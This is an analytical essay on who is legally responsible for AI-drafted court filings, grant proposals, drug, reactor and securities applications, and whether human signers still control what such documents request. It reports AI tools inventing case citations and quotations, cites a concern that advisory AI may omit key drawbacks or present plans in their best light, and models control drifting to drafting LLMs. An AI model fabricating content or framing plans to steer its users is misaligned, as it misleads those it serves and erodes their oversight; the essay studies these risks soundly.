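Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every motion and brief in a federal civil case, and people without a lawyer must sign their own. Whoever presents the document certifies, to the best of their knowledge and after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its purpose is proper, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after investigation. The signer therefore certifies that they believed what the brief says after checking it properly, but doesn't guarantee that all of it is right.

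The rule applies whoever drafted the brief. Lawyers were signing their juniors' work long before LLMs existed, so judges didn't need a new rule for ChatGPT. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first widely known case of this kind, the judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure that their filings are accurate. Judge Katherine Polk Failla explains in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) that they must at least read the cases they cite, because an invented court opinion is not existing law.

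How much fault a judge must find before penalising a lawyer depends on who raises the problem and in which court. If an opponent asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyer normally has 21 days to withdraw the document, and carelessness is enough for a penalty. If the judge raises the problem, the lawyer gets no grace period, and in Failla's court, a federal court in New York, the judge must find bad faith. A federal judge in Pennsylvania applied a lower standard in April 2026, according to *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. She wrote that a lawyer's duties "do not disappear solely because an attorney chooses to outsource his labor ..." and asked only whether the lawyer should have known that his citations were wrong. He clearly should have, because he had practised for nearly 40 years and had already paid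 more than $73,000 in sanctions.

### A client that lost its case

In the Flycatcher case, a toy company sued Affable Avenue and other sellers for trademark infringement. Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief in June 2025 asking the court to dismiss the claims. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, noticed and urged Feldman to withdraw the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check the replacement and falsely told him that he had already notified the court.

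MacMull reported the errors himself, and Failla ordered Feldman to explain them. In his response, Feldman invoked the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal and attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca* that does not appear in that decision. Days before the hearing, he submitted a third document, which cited another nonexistent case.

Feldman said he had run the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs, but admitted that he had never fully checked the citations himself. He could have used a legal database at a bar association library, but said he had no time to go. Failla didn't believe all of this, but held that even if it were true, he would have violated Rule 11 by citing cases he hadn't read. Relying on FundingClaw's self-review agent, which scores FundingClaw's own grant proposals, would presumably be no better an excuse in court.

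In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so Flycatcher won against it without the court deciding whether its claims were right. She weighed Feldman's bad faith, the harm to others, his repeated errors, his failure to correct them and the likelihood of more. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), it was enough for bad faith that he "consciously avoided learning" whether the cases he cited were real, even without proof that he knew they were fake.

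The findings were about Feldman's conduct, but his client, Affable, lost the case because the law treats a lawyer's acts as the client's own. Affable's remedy would presumably be to sue him for malpractice. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that Feldman also had to pay $38,877.59 for the work MacMull had done on the false citations. Failla reasoned that courts depend on opposing lawyers to report such errors. Payments like this give those lawyers a financial reason to look for AI mistakes, in addition to the wish to win.

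### Firms that had policies

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms, had far more resources than Feldman, who worked alone, and it advises OpenAI on the safe use of AI. Its emergency motion in a bankruptcy case, filed on 9 April 2026, contained inaccurate citations, some of them AI hallucinations. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, another large firm, found the errors.

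In a letter to the court, Andrew Dietderich, who leads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, took responsibility for AI hallucinations in a filing and blamed no one else. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* reproduces the letter. The firm gives lawyers access to AI only after they complete two training modules, which include the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Somebody ignored this policy, and the firm's separate citation review missed the errors. David Lat, the legal journalist who broke the story, infers that an associate did the research, because nobody would pay a partner $2,500 an hour to do it. In the letter, Dietderich also corrected mistakes that people probably made without AI.

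In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware state court had to decide how much a policy like this protects a firm. A senior partner at Richards, Layton & Finger, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had signed a brief containing invented quotations and legal claims. He was testing a tool that the firm had not approved for general use. According to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), he used it to draft and condense arguments, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying them.

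The partner's correction made matters worse. It removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the claims they had supported. The brief cited one real case for the idea that company managers usually have a personal financial stake in the business. As Vice Chancellor Will (2026) pointed out in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, that case is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and contains no such idea. This kind of error is harder to catch than a made-up case, because a database search confirms that the cited case exists and only reading it reveals that it is about something else.

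On 13 November 2026, Will fined the partner $2,500, which he had to pay himself. She accepted that senior lawyers may have others check citations, but held that the duty to make a reasonable inquiry stays with the signer. Under the Delaware court's version of Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. Will did not sanction this firm because it had barred unapproved AI tools since 2023, adopted a full policy in July 2025 and trained more than 200 employees. *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026) also reports both outcomes.

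Neither firm's policy stopped the false citations, but in Delaware the policy determined who was held responsible for them. That seems fair to a firm that made a real effort, and it encourages others to train their staff. But it also lets an institution protect itself with written rules and training while its signers keep missing errors.

### The lawyer who received the brief at the last minute

Another Delaware case, this time in federal court, involved a lawyer who did little more than sign a brief. Out-of-state lawyers often have to work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practise in that court, who may have had no part in drafting. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that the local counsel in this case said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that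 he and two other lawyers had all violated rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two.

The late arrival of the brief therefore did not excuse the local lawyer from his duties, though it may have spared him a penalty. Such leniency is humane, since he neither introduced the false citations nor tried to shift the blame to his colleagues. But if judges granted it routinely, local lawyers would have less reason to insist on seeing a brief in time to read it.

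His candour may have helped as much as his late involvement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination* (2026) describes a review of 100 recent American cases by the analyst Adam Feldman. Lawyers who promptly admitted their errors faced serious consequences much less often, and those who blamed others or gave misleading explanations faced them more often. Small errors are easier to admit, which may explain part of the difference. Nearly every lawyer whose errors mattered greatly to the case faced a serious consequence.

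The European Court of Human Rights also distinguishes between representatives of the same client. In November 2026 it barred a Romanian lawyer from representing anyone before it for two years but let her client's other representative continue, according to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026). The barred lawyer had used AI to draft submissions that cited nonexistent cases, fictitious paragraphs of real judgments, and real decisions that contradicted her arguments.

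### How often it happens

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). There were 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

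Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools. That is plausible, but a court may rule months after a filing, and the latest rulings may take time to reach the database, so recent counts may be incomplete. Better tools may also produce fewer invented cases but more real ones that don't support the argument, and opponents are more likely to miss those errors.

The total counts decisions rather than lawyers punished. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the entries on 12 October and found 1,492 from the United States. Of these, 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. Among the lawyers' cases, 116 led to a professional sanction such as a suspension, and the median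 dollar figure, where there was one, was $3,000. In March 2026, a federal court in Oregon ordered one lawyer to pay $109,700, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

The entries for 466 of the 587 lawyers' cases don't identify the AI tool. A judge doesn't need to know which tool was used, because a false citation is visible in the filing and the signer is answerable for it. Some courts still require lawyers to label AI-assisted text. Joe Patrice, a lawyer turned journalist, told KIOS that such labels will soon be useless because nearly all the software lawyers use will include AI.

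Courts are also unusually good at exposing errors. An opponent with money at stake reads the citations, and the judge's ruling is usually public. A grant proposal has no opponent and stays confidential, so proposals could contain many more false references than the handful of public cases suggests.

### Who is liable for the other documents

An institution is often liable for these documents rather than the person who signed them. The table summarises the main American rules, including those for private fundraising, which may not involve a signature.

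| Document and rule | Who is liable | For what | Fault required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing (Rule 11) | The signer or presenter, and usually the firm | Improper purpose, or claims without a basis in law or evidence | No reasonable inquiry; in some courts bad faith, if the judge raises it |
| Federal grant (False Claims Act) | The institution, and any person who causes a false claim | Material falsehoods used to obtain payment | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard |
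| Drug application (FDA rules and criminal law) | The company; individuals for crimes | Untrue statements of material fact | None for losing the approval; knowing and wilful falsehood for a crime |
| Reactor application (10 CFR 50.9) | The applicant; individuals under a separate rule | Information that is incomplete or inaccurate in a material respect | None for the applicant; deliberate misconduct for individuals |
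| Prospectus (Section 11 of the Securities Act) | The company, signers, directors, underwriters, and experts for their own parts | Material misstatements and misleading omissions | None for the company; others must prove they took reasonable care |
| Private pitch (Rule 10b-5) | Whoever makes the statement | Material misstatements and half-truths | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |

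On the standard form for a federal grant, an authorised official certifies that the application is true, complete and accurate to the best of their knowledge. NIH also requires universities to collect a similar assurance from the principal investigator. Liability under the False Claims Act is three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. If a court treated a whole $500,000 grant as the loss, the university would owe $1.5 million before penalties. Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle allegations that it had used a technician's falsified data in grant applications and reports.

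Ordinary carelessness does not create liability under the Act. A PI who overlooks one invented reference in a long proposal is probably safe, especially if the reference made no difference to the award. A PI who knows that LLMs invent references and submits 60 of them unread is at greater risk, because the Act covers deliberate ignorance, which resembles the conscious avoidance that Failla found in Feldman. Pleading ignorance also gets harder as the problem becomes better known. A federal judge in Louisiana wrote in May 2026 that ignorance of the risks of AI "is no longer an excuse", according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

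On a US drug application, a responsible official certifies that the data and information "have been reviewed" and are true and accurate to the best of their knowledge. The wording doesn't require the official to have done the reviewing, which would be impossible for an application of many thousands of pages. But under international guidelines for the study reports inside the application, the lead investigator or the company's responsible medical officer should sign a statement that they have read the report and that it accurately describes the trial. However quickly AI drafts the report, the signer still has to read it for that statement to be true.

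The FDA can refuse or withdraw approval over an untrue statement of material fact even if nobody lied. If it finds a pattern of such statements, it can also stop reviewing the company's other applications until it has established which data are reliable. That would cost most companies far more than a fine. A company official who knowingly and wilfully lies to a federal agency commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

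The rule for reactors is the strictest about accuracy. An applicant to the NRC must provide information that is "complete and accurate in all material respects", and an honest mistake can still be a violation. In 1978 a federal appeals court upheld a penalty against Virginia Electric and Power over false statements about a geological fault at its North Anna site, without requiring proof that the company knew they were false. The applicant would therefore be in violation if the leak rate of 10,500 that Microsoft's tool produced in Idaho were material and reached the NRC. An engineer who missed the error would not be personally liable, because individuals are liable only for deliberate misconduct.

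The chief executive, the chief financial officer, the principal accounting officer and a majority of the directors must sign the filing, and Section 11 lets investors sue any of them over a material falsehood. Someone who bought at an offering price of $20 and still holds shares worth $12 can claim $8 a share, unless the defendants prove that the price fell for other reasons. The company is strictly liable, but every other defendant can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the text. For parts that rest on an expert's authority, such as the audited accounts, defendants other than the company and the expert need only show that they had no reason to doubt them.

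Section 11 does not make people liable for writing a prospectus, so a law firm or an LLM can draft every page without being on its list of liable parties. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the judge held two of BarChris's founders liable as directors and signers. They had little education and may never have read the prospectus, but the judge considered it irrelevant whether they had read or understood it. A founder who signs an AI-written prospectus after a quick look is in the same position.

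### What the duties leave out

These rules mainly concern whether statements are true and whether someone took care to check them. If the computer scientist who let software frame the research questions confirms every fact in the finished proposal, the certification is honest and the university faces no liability under the False Claims Act. Neither the form nor the Act requires anyone to explain why the project deserves money more than another does, or why it needs a third student. NIH's certification about original ideas is an exception, but most federal funders have nothing like it.

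Rule 11 comes closest to covering the choice of what to ask for, because the signer certifies that the filing has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay. This rules out some bad reasons for a request but doesn't require the signer to have thought of a good one. Lawyers' professional rules go a little further by leaving the aims of a case, including whether to settle, to the client, but they don't prevent the client from adopting aims suggested by a chatbot.

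A request can also succeed even if the document supporting it is faulty. In the Louisiana case, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite hallucinations because they are right on the merits.

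Framing can create liability when an omission makes a true statement misleading. A company that announced rising sales but left out the loss of its largest customer could be liable under Section 11. Emphasis is much harder to challenge. A regulator may complain that a toxicity summary as lopsided as AutoIND's is badly written, but will struggle to call it untrue if it describes a harmful effect correctly on page 40. Investors usually can't sue over vague praise either, such as a claim to have a world-class team. An LLM that has learned which true facts to put first, and which adjectives carry no legal risk, can make a document considerably more persuasive without exposing its signer to liability.

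Company directors have a duty to inform themselves before they decide. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent because they had approved its sale after a two-hour meeting without studying the agreement. A board that gave as little thought to an AI's plan to raise $1 billion might be found negligent too. But the duty is to consider the decision properly, so a board that asks good questions and then adopts the AI's plan unchanged has complied. In 1986 Delaware began letting companies exempt their directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness.

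## Arguments over whether signing keeps acquisition in human hands

Signers can meet all these legal duties without choosing what their institutions acquire, so meeting them doesn't show whether the signers are still in control.

### Why the signer may still be in charge

People were winning money with text written by others long before ChatGPT. Politicians have speechwriters, universities have grant offices, and companies have law firms that write most of a prospectus. People don't regard the speechwriter as governing the country or the law firm as running the company, so writing the text does not by itself give the writer control.

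The signer also has powers that the drafter lacks. A PI can refuse to submit a proposal, however good it looks. The signer or the institution may have to pay if the document turns out to be false, which gives them a reason to read it. When the award arrives, the university holds the money and the PI decides whom to hire, so people get another chance to think about what the money is for.

These are good reasons to believe that people can stop an acquisition they dislike, but weaker evidence that they choose the ones that go ahead. A principal investigator who receives one finished proposal on the day of the deadline can refuse it only by not applying for money in that round.

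The comparison with ghostwriters also leaves out the questions a human drafter asks. A grant officer who spends three weeks on a budget will probably phone to ask whether the project needs a third student, and the scientist has to think of an answer. FundingClaw can pause for corrections, but it can also turn a topic and a short summary into a full proposal with no further input from its user. Users can have an LLM prompt them with the grant officer's questions, but they can now also skip them.

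### Why control may have passed to the drafter

Someone who asks an LLM for a proposal sees the one it wrote and none of the projects it could have proposed instead. Gwern cites a related worry from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that when an AI system only gives advice, its summary of a plan may leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or present the plan in the most attractive light. As with AutoIND's toxicity summaries, checking the facts wouldn't reveal the problem.

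The wording further weakens the signer's review, because the signer is the first to read prose that an LLM has tuned to persuade a panel. Familiarity with the tool probably weakens it too. Gwern argues that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them.

Human staff can have the same influence as an AI drafter. A junior lawyer decides which arguments the partner sees, and a division manager decides which investments reach the board. In all these cases, the influence depends on how much the person in charge already knows when the recommendation arrives.

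### Aghion and Tirole's model with an LLM as the drafter

Aghion and Tirole turned that idea into a model of a superior and a subordinate, here the signer and the drafter. At first, neither can tell the several possible projects apart. Each then investigates and learns either what every project is worth or nothing at all. The signer's probability of learning is *E*, and the drafter's is *e*.

An informed signer picks their own favourite project, whatever the drafter recommends. An uninformed signer accepts an informed drafter's recommendation. This is rational, because in the model the recommended project is never worse than doing nothing, while a project picked blindly could be a disaster. If neither party is informed, they do nothing. The drafter therefore has real authority when the drafter is informed and the signer isn't, which has probability

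(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose an LLM can nearly always find a workable project, so *e* is 0.95. A computer scientist who has worked on the problem for years might have an *E* of 0.9, so the LLM makes the decision with probability (1 − 0.9) × 0.95, or about 0.10. A colleague who only skims the PDF might have an *E* of 0.1, which raises the probability to (1 − 0.1) × 0.95, or about 0.86.

The model also suggests that *E* falls when a superior has more subordinates, because each gets less attention. A PI who can now commission ten proposals will therefore know less about any one of them. Urgency also lowers *E*, because when a project loses value quickly, the superior investigates briefly or not at all before approving it. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to approve what they receive if they get involved only when the document arrives.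 The local lawyer in Delaware who received his brief at the last minute was in the same position.

In the model, human subordinates put less effort into finding good projects when they expect the boss to overrule them, so a boss can gain by supervising them less. An LLM presumably doesn't write a worse proposal just because its user is likely to discard it, so one of the better arguments for supervising the drafter less doesn't apply to LLMs.

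Signers who know little may have more control than the model suggests. Aghion and Tirole mention a variant in which one of the projects would cause a loss and the subordinate can prove which one it is. An uninformed superior can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled that project out. A veto is therefore useful even to an uninformed signer if the drafter can supply evidence the signer can verify. A drug company can ask for proof that each number in a study report matches the trial data, but it is much harder to demand proof that a research question is the right one to spend three years on.

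### When the drafter's favourite project also suits the signer

So far the calculation ignores whether the drafter's choice is any good for the signer. Let *B* be the value to the signer of their own favourite project, and let *α* be the chance that the drafter favours the same one. In the simplest version, the drafter's favourite is worth nothing to the signer if the two differ. Before subtracting the cost of checking, the signer can expect

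*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

The first term covers cases where the signer decides, and the second covers cases where the drafter decides. With *e* at 0.95, this gives the following shares of *B*.

| | Signer informed 90% of the time | Signer informed 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Favourites match half the time (*α* = 0.5) | 94.8% | 52.8% |
| Favourites match 90% of the time (*α* = 0.9) | 98.6% | 87.0% |
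| Favourites always match (*α* = 1) | 99.5% | 95.5% |
| Chance that the drafter decides | 10% | 86% |

If the drafter's preferences always match the signer's, a signer who hardly looks loses only 4 points, so delegation is almost harmless and anyone with a busy laboratory should probably delegate. But the last row doesn't depend on *α*. The software still makes the decision 86% of the time, and in those cases the signer gets a good result without having chosen it.

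That loss becomes practical if *α* falls, perhaps because the supplier updates the LLM or the scientist's interests change. If the favourites match only half the time, the inattentive signer's expected result drops from 95.5% to 52.8%. Someone who has stopped investigating would also struggle to notice the drop, because checking whether the software's choices still match their goals means working out what they would have chosen and comparing.

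If the model is right, people will also stop investigating. A small increase in *E* improves the signer's result at a rate of (1 − *αe*) × *B*, and a sensible signer investigates until the extra effort outweighs the gain. With *e* at 0.95, the rate is 0.525*B* when the favourites match half the time, 0.145*B* when they match 90% of the time and 0.05*B* when they always match. The more capable and better aligned the software becomes, the less a signer gains by checking it. People could therefore hand over control through a series of individually reasonable decisions, without any deception.

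### Responding to human reasons

Philosophers working on autonomous weapons have faced a similar problem, because many governments want a person to stay "in the loop" but haven't agreed on what that person must do. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that presence isn't enough, since someone who only pushes a button when a light goes on affects the outcome but has little control over it. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

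Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would have behaved differently if these had been different. One example of a system that fails this requirement is image software that correctly labeled photographs of wolves and huskies, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

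A grant budget can fail in the same way if it is based on past awards, as the image software's answers were based on snow. Suppose the computer scientist discovers that a public dataset will save a year of work, so the project needs two students instead of three. If she knows why the third student was there, she will cut the post. If the drafting software included three students because successful proposals usually do, and she never considered why, she will leave the budget unchanged.

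Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to both understand what it can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company may know that LLMs invent references but feel no responsibility for any particular grant, while the official who signs for the university accepts responsibility but thinks the software has checked the references. Someone would still be legally liable to pay, but neither the engineer nor the official would have had meaningful control.

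This account leaves some room for delegation because it doesn't require a person to approve every action. Responsibility can go back to an earlier decision, as it does when a drunk driver causes an accident after choosing to drink. A pilot should check before take-off whether the aircraft's systems will let them do their job. By the same reasoning, a university should find out before buying drafting software whether its scientists will have the time and knowledge to check the output.

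The account is less helpful on whose reasons should count, which it treats as a further moral question. A proposal that an LLM has tuned to a panel responds very well to human reasons, but those reasons are the panel's. In resource acquisition, the applicant's reasons for wanting the money surely must also count, and a signature doesn't establish that they played any part in shaping the proposal.

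### Blame without control

The signer may also be blamed for something they could hardly have prevented. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. When a technological system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But the operators hadn't designed the control room, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the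 accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

Elish's idea doesn't fit well with most of the lawyers whom judges have punished for invented citations. Steven Feldman had control that the operators, with no gauge to read, lacked. He could have looked up his cases in a library but didn't. The idea fits better where an institution sets a workload that makes proper checking impossible. If a company gives one writer eight days to approve a 3,000-page report, and the writer misses an error on page 2,100, most of the fault lies with whoever set the schedule.

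Liability rules sometimes reduce and sometimes increase the risk that signers become what Elish calls moral crumple zones, people blamed for failures they had little control over. Under the False Claims Act the university usually pays, so the people who decide how many proposals a scientist must submit have something to lose. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a written policy and training protected the firm. Another institution could copy both but leave its staff no time to follow them, and its signers would then be crumple zones.

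Liability gives people a reason to investigate, so it should raise *E*, Aghion and Tirole's term for the principal's effort to become informed. How much it rises depends on whether the signer can do the checking at all.

### How well people judge AI-written proposals

Several studies have measured how fast LLMs draft, but there is less evidence on how well people check the results. In one of the closest experiments, reported in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) took eight research ideas that experts had outlined without AI. For each idea, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one from the same title, background and goal. The LLMs were mid-2025 versions, and nobody edited their plans.

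Four faculty members and senior postdocs then read all 32 plans without being told who had written them. They knew the general field but were not necessarily experts on each topic. The same is true of many panel members and many officials who sign for universities. The readers gave the AI plans an average of 3.51 out of 5 and the human plans 3.52. They correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, and individual accuracy ranged from 59 to 88%.

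In their comments, the reviewers often attributed a plan to AI because it had an unrealistic timeline or irrelevant methods, but the same feature could look human to one reviewer and artificial to another. One reviewer guessed "AI" for a plan partly because they had already picked two humans. A competent scientist who reads a plan carefully therefore can't reliably tell whether anyone who knows the topic stands behind it.

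The study is small, and its four reviewers also co-wrote the paper. The equal scores may mean that the plans were equally good. The reviewers also had no stake in the project, whereas a PI who will have to do the work has more reason to ask whether the timeline is possible.

A signer who lacks the time to check a draft could have another LLM check it. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM reviewers noticed flaws planted in six real proposals to a British research council. The flaws affected the funding, timeline, team's competence, fit with the call, clarity or expected impact. Reviewing one section at a time worked best, while simulating an expert panel with several AI personas did no better than a single reading. The LLMs readily noticed when a proposal didn't fit the call, but mostly missed the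 flaws in clarity. People who assessed the AI feedback found it largely valid, but more focused on compliance than on the proposal as a whole.

LLM checking therefore helps a signer tell whether a proposal follows the rules, but it is less useful for deciding whether the project is worth doing. The same method would work well on people. A university could plant flaws in drafts that scientists were about to approve, vary the deadlines, and see how often the scientists caught them.

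A simpler measure, which Aghion and Tirole suggest, is to count how often superiors overrule their subordinates. Universities could record how often scientists reject an AI draft or change its aims. Aghion and Tirole warn that a low count can mislead, because subordinates don't propose what they expect the boss to refuse. An LLM that has learned what its user likes would also lower the count, so a scientist who never rejects a draft may be inattentive or may just be getting drafts that already match their preferences.

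### Whether careful applicants lose to careless ones

Gwern argues that AI systems that act will displace those that only advise, partly because human involvement limits speed. If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. As the software improves, reducing the person's share of the work becomes the obvious way to save time. At Novo Nordisk, where a draft takes ten minutes and the quality checks take perhaps six working days, doubling the drafting speed would save five minutes, while halving the time spent on checks would save three days.

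Gwern also gives an example in which human checking stopped helping. In "advanced chess", people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

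Chess is an easy case for the argument because it has a clear winner and a program can practise it millions of times. Applications differ from one another, and whether checking them is worthwhile depends on whether anybody notices mistakes and whether an applicant can make up for poor quality by submitting more applications.

Suppose two scientists each have 120 hours for grant writing. One spends 20 hours on each proposal and has a 15% chance with each. The other spends two hours and has a 10% chance, because reviewers notice some of the errors. Without a limit on applications, the careful scientist submits six proposals and can expect 0.9 awards, while the careless one submits 60 and can expect six. Under NIH's cap of six applications a year, the careless scientist's expected number falls to 0.6. The careful scientist can now expect more awards, although the careless one has 108 hours left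 for research. These figures are invented, but they show that a limit on applications can protect careful applicants even if it doesn't detect AI.

Carelessness looks like a losing strategy in court if the opponent reads the citations. It is also risky in drug approval, where a rejected application can delay a company by more than a year. The argument that competition rewards carelessness is strongest for grants and early investor pitches, where few readers check the details and an applicant can try many funders. But none of the studies of AI-written proposals and pitches compared applicants who checked their drafts carefully with those who didn't, so the argument is still a prediction even in those areas.

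How fast the pressure grows depends partly on how fast AI agents learn to do whole jobs. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

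A client who accepted all of the newer system's work without checking it would still get inferior work more often than not, so checking is worthwhile for now. If its success rate reached 95%, many clients would reasonably stop checking. The index doesn't cover the choice of what to ask for, because the client has already made that choice in each project's instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of argument from single decisions to whole societies. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and thinking. As AI takes over that work, people could gradually lose influence over the economy and the state, without a sudden leap in capabilities or a hostile AI. They think the result could be an existential catastrophe.

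Part of this argument fits AI-written applications well. When a company needed dozens of people to write up a trial, any of them could object to a misleading sentence, or at least question it. A team of three using AI has fewer people who might do so. No rule gave the writers a veto, but their participation was a modest check on the company.

The larger conclusion needs much more support than this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Institutions can also respond, as funders did by capping applications and courts did by fining lawyers. Those responses have been patchy, but they are evidence against a one-way loss of influence.

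### A few LLMs drafting for thousands of institutions

Each signer sees only their own document, so nobody signs for the combined effect of all the documents. If thousands of scientists use the same few LLMs, one LLM's tendency can appear in thousands of requests, each of which looks reasonable. This may partly explain why proposals have become more like those that won awards earlier.

Trivial increases in individual budgets could add up to a large sum. Suppose an update makes a popular LLM recommend 5% more computing time, and 10,000 applicants who would each have budgeted $40,000 for computing follow its advice. Each asks for an extra $2,000, which few PIs or reviewers would question, but together they ask for an extra $20 million. Nobody decided to spend more on computing, and the LLM's supplier might not know that the update had this effect.

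The supplier of a popular LLM can change the advice that thousands of applicants receive overnight. Law firms and grant offices also spread habits, which is why prospectuses sound alike, but there are many firms and offices, and their staff hold different opinions. An individual signer can't detect a shift in the LLM's advice, however carefully they read, but a funder could by comparing budgets from before and after an update.

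### AI on both sides of an application

Funders and investors increasingly use LLMs to read what other LLMs have written. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether this favours applicants who use AI. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five LLMs write alternatives. The same LLMs then chose between the human and AI versions, for example by recommending one of two products to a client. The researchers presented every pair in both orders.

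On average, the LLMs chose the AI version for about 78% of the products, 61% of the papers and 63% of the films. The gap between LLMs and people was largest for products, where the five LLMs chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time and human judges chose them 36% of the time.

The comparison with people matters because the LLMs might have picked the better text. That seems unlikely for products, unless LLMs can detect signs of quality that people can't. The result for papers is less clear. In a 2024 preprint of the study, Laurito and colleagues called it inconclusive because their human judges also tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts.

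The order of the texts also affected many choices, which can make a strong preference for AI text look mild. The preprint gives the example of an LLM that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the other 20% picks the AI version nine times out of ten. Because every pair appears in both orders, the AI version is the first text in half of the order-driven choices, so its total is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%, or 58%.

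An applicant might wonder whether to write with the same LLM that the funder uses. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the published data to find out. The method splits the share of choices won by an AI text into parts:

share = average + appeal of the writer + leaning of the judge + own-model bonus + noise

The bonus applies only when the same LLM is both writer and judge. Żatuchin estimated it at 1.9 percentage points across the three tests, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could well be zero. With this data, Żatuchin would probably have detected a bonus of 5 points but could easily have missed one of 2.

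If LLMs share the same bias, an applicant doesn't need to know which one the funder uses, because almost any good LLM will do. In that case, a funder also can't remove the bias just by buying from a different supplier than its applicants use.

Laurito and colleagues used LLMs that are now old, but the physics experiment found the same preference for AI writing in newer ones. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI plans an average of about 4.5 and the human plans 3.6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave them 4.4 and 3.5. The human reviewers saw no difference. Claude Opus 4.8 gave Claude the lowest marks of the three AI writers, which fits Żatuchin's finding that LLMs don't noticeably favour their own model family.

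The scoring guide may explain some of the gap. It gave top marks for naming tools precisely and addressing risks, and the AI plans tended to include long lists of tools and a standard step for reducing risk. An LLM that checks whether each item is present will reward this more than a scientist who asks whether the list makes sense. This would fit Thorne and colleagues' finding that LLM reviewers concentrate on compliance.

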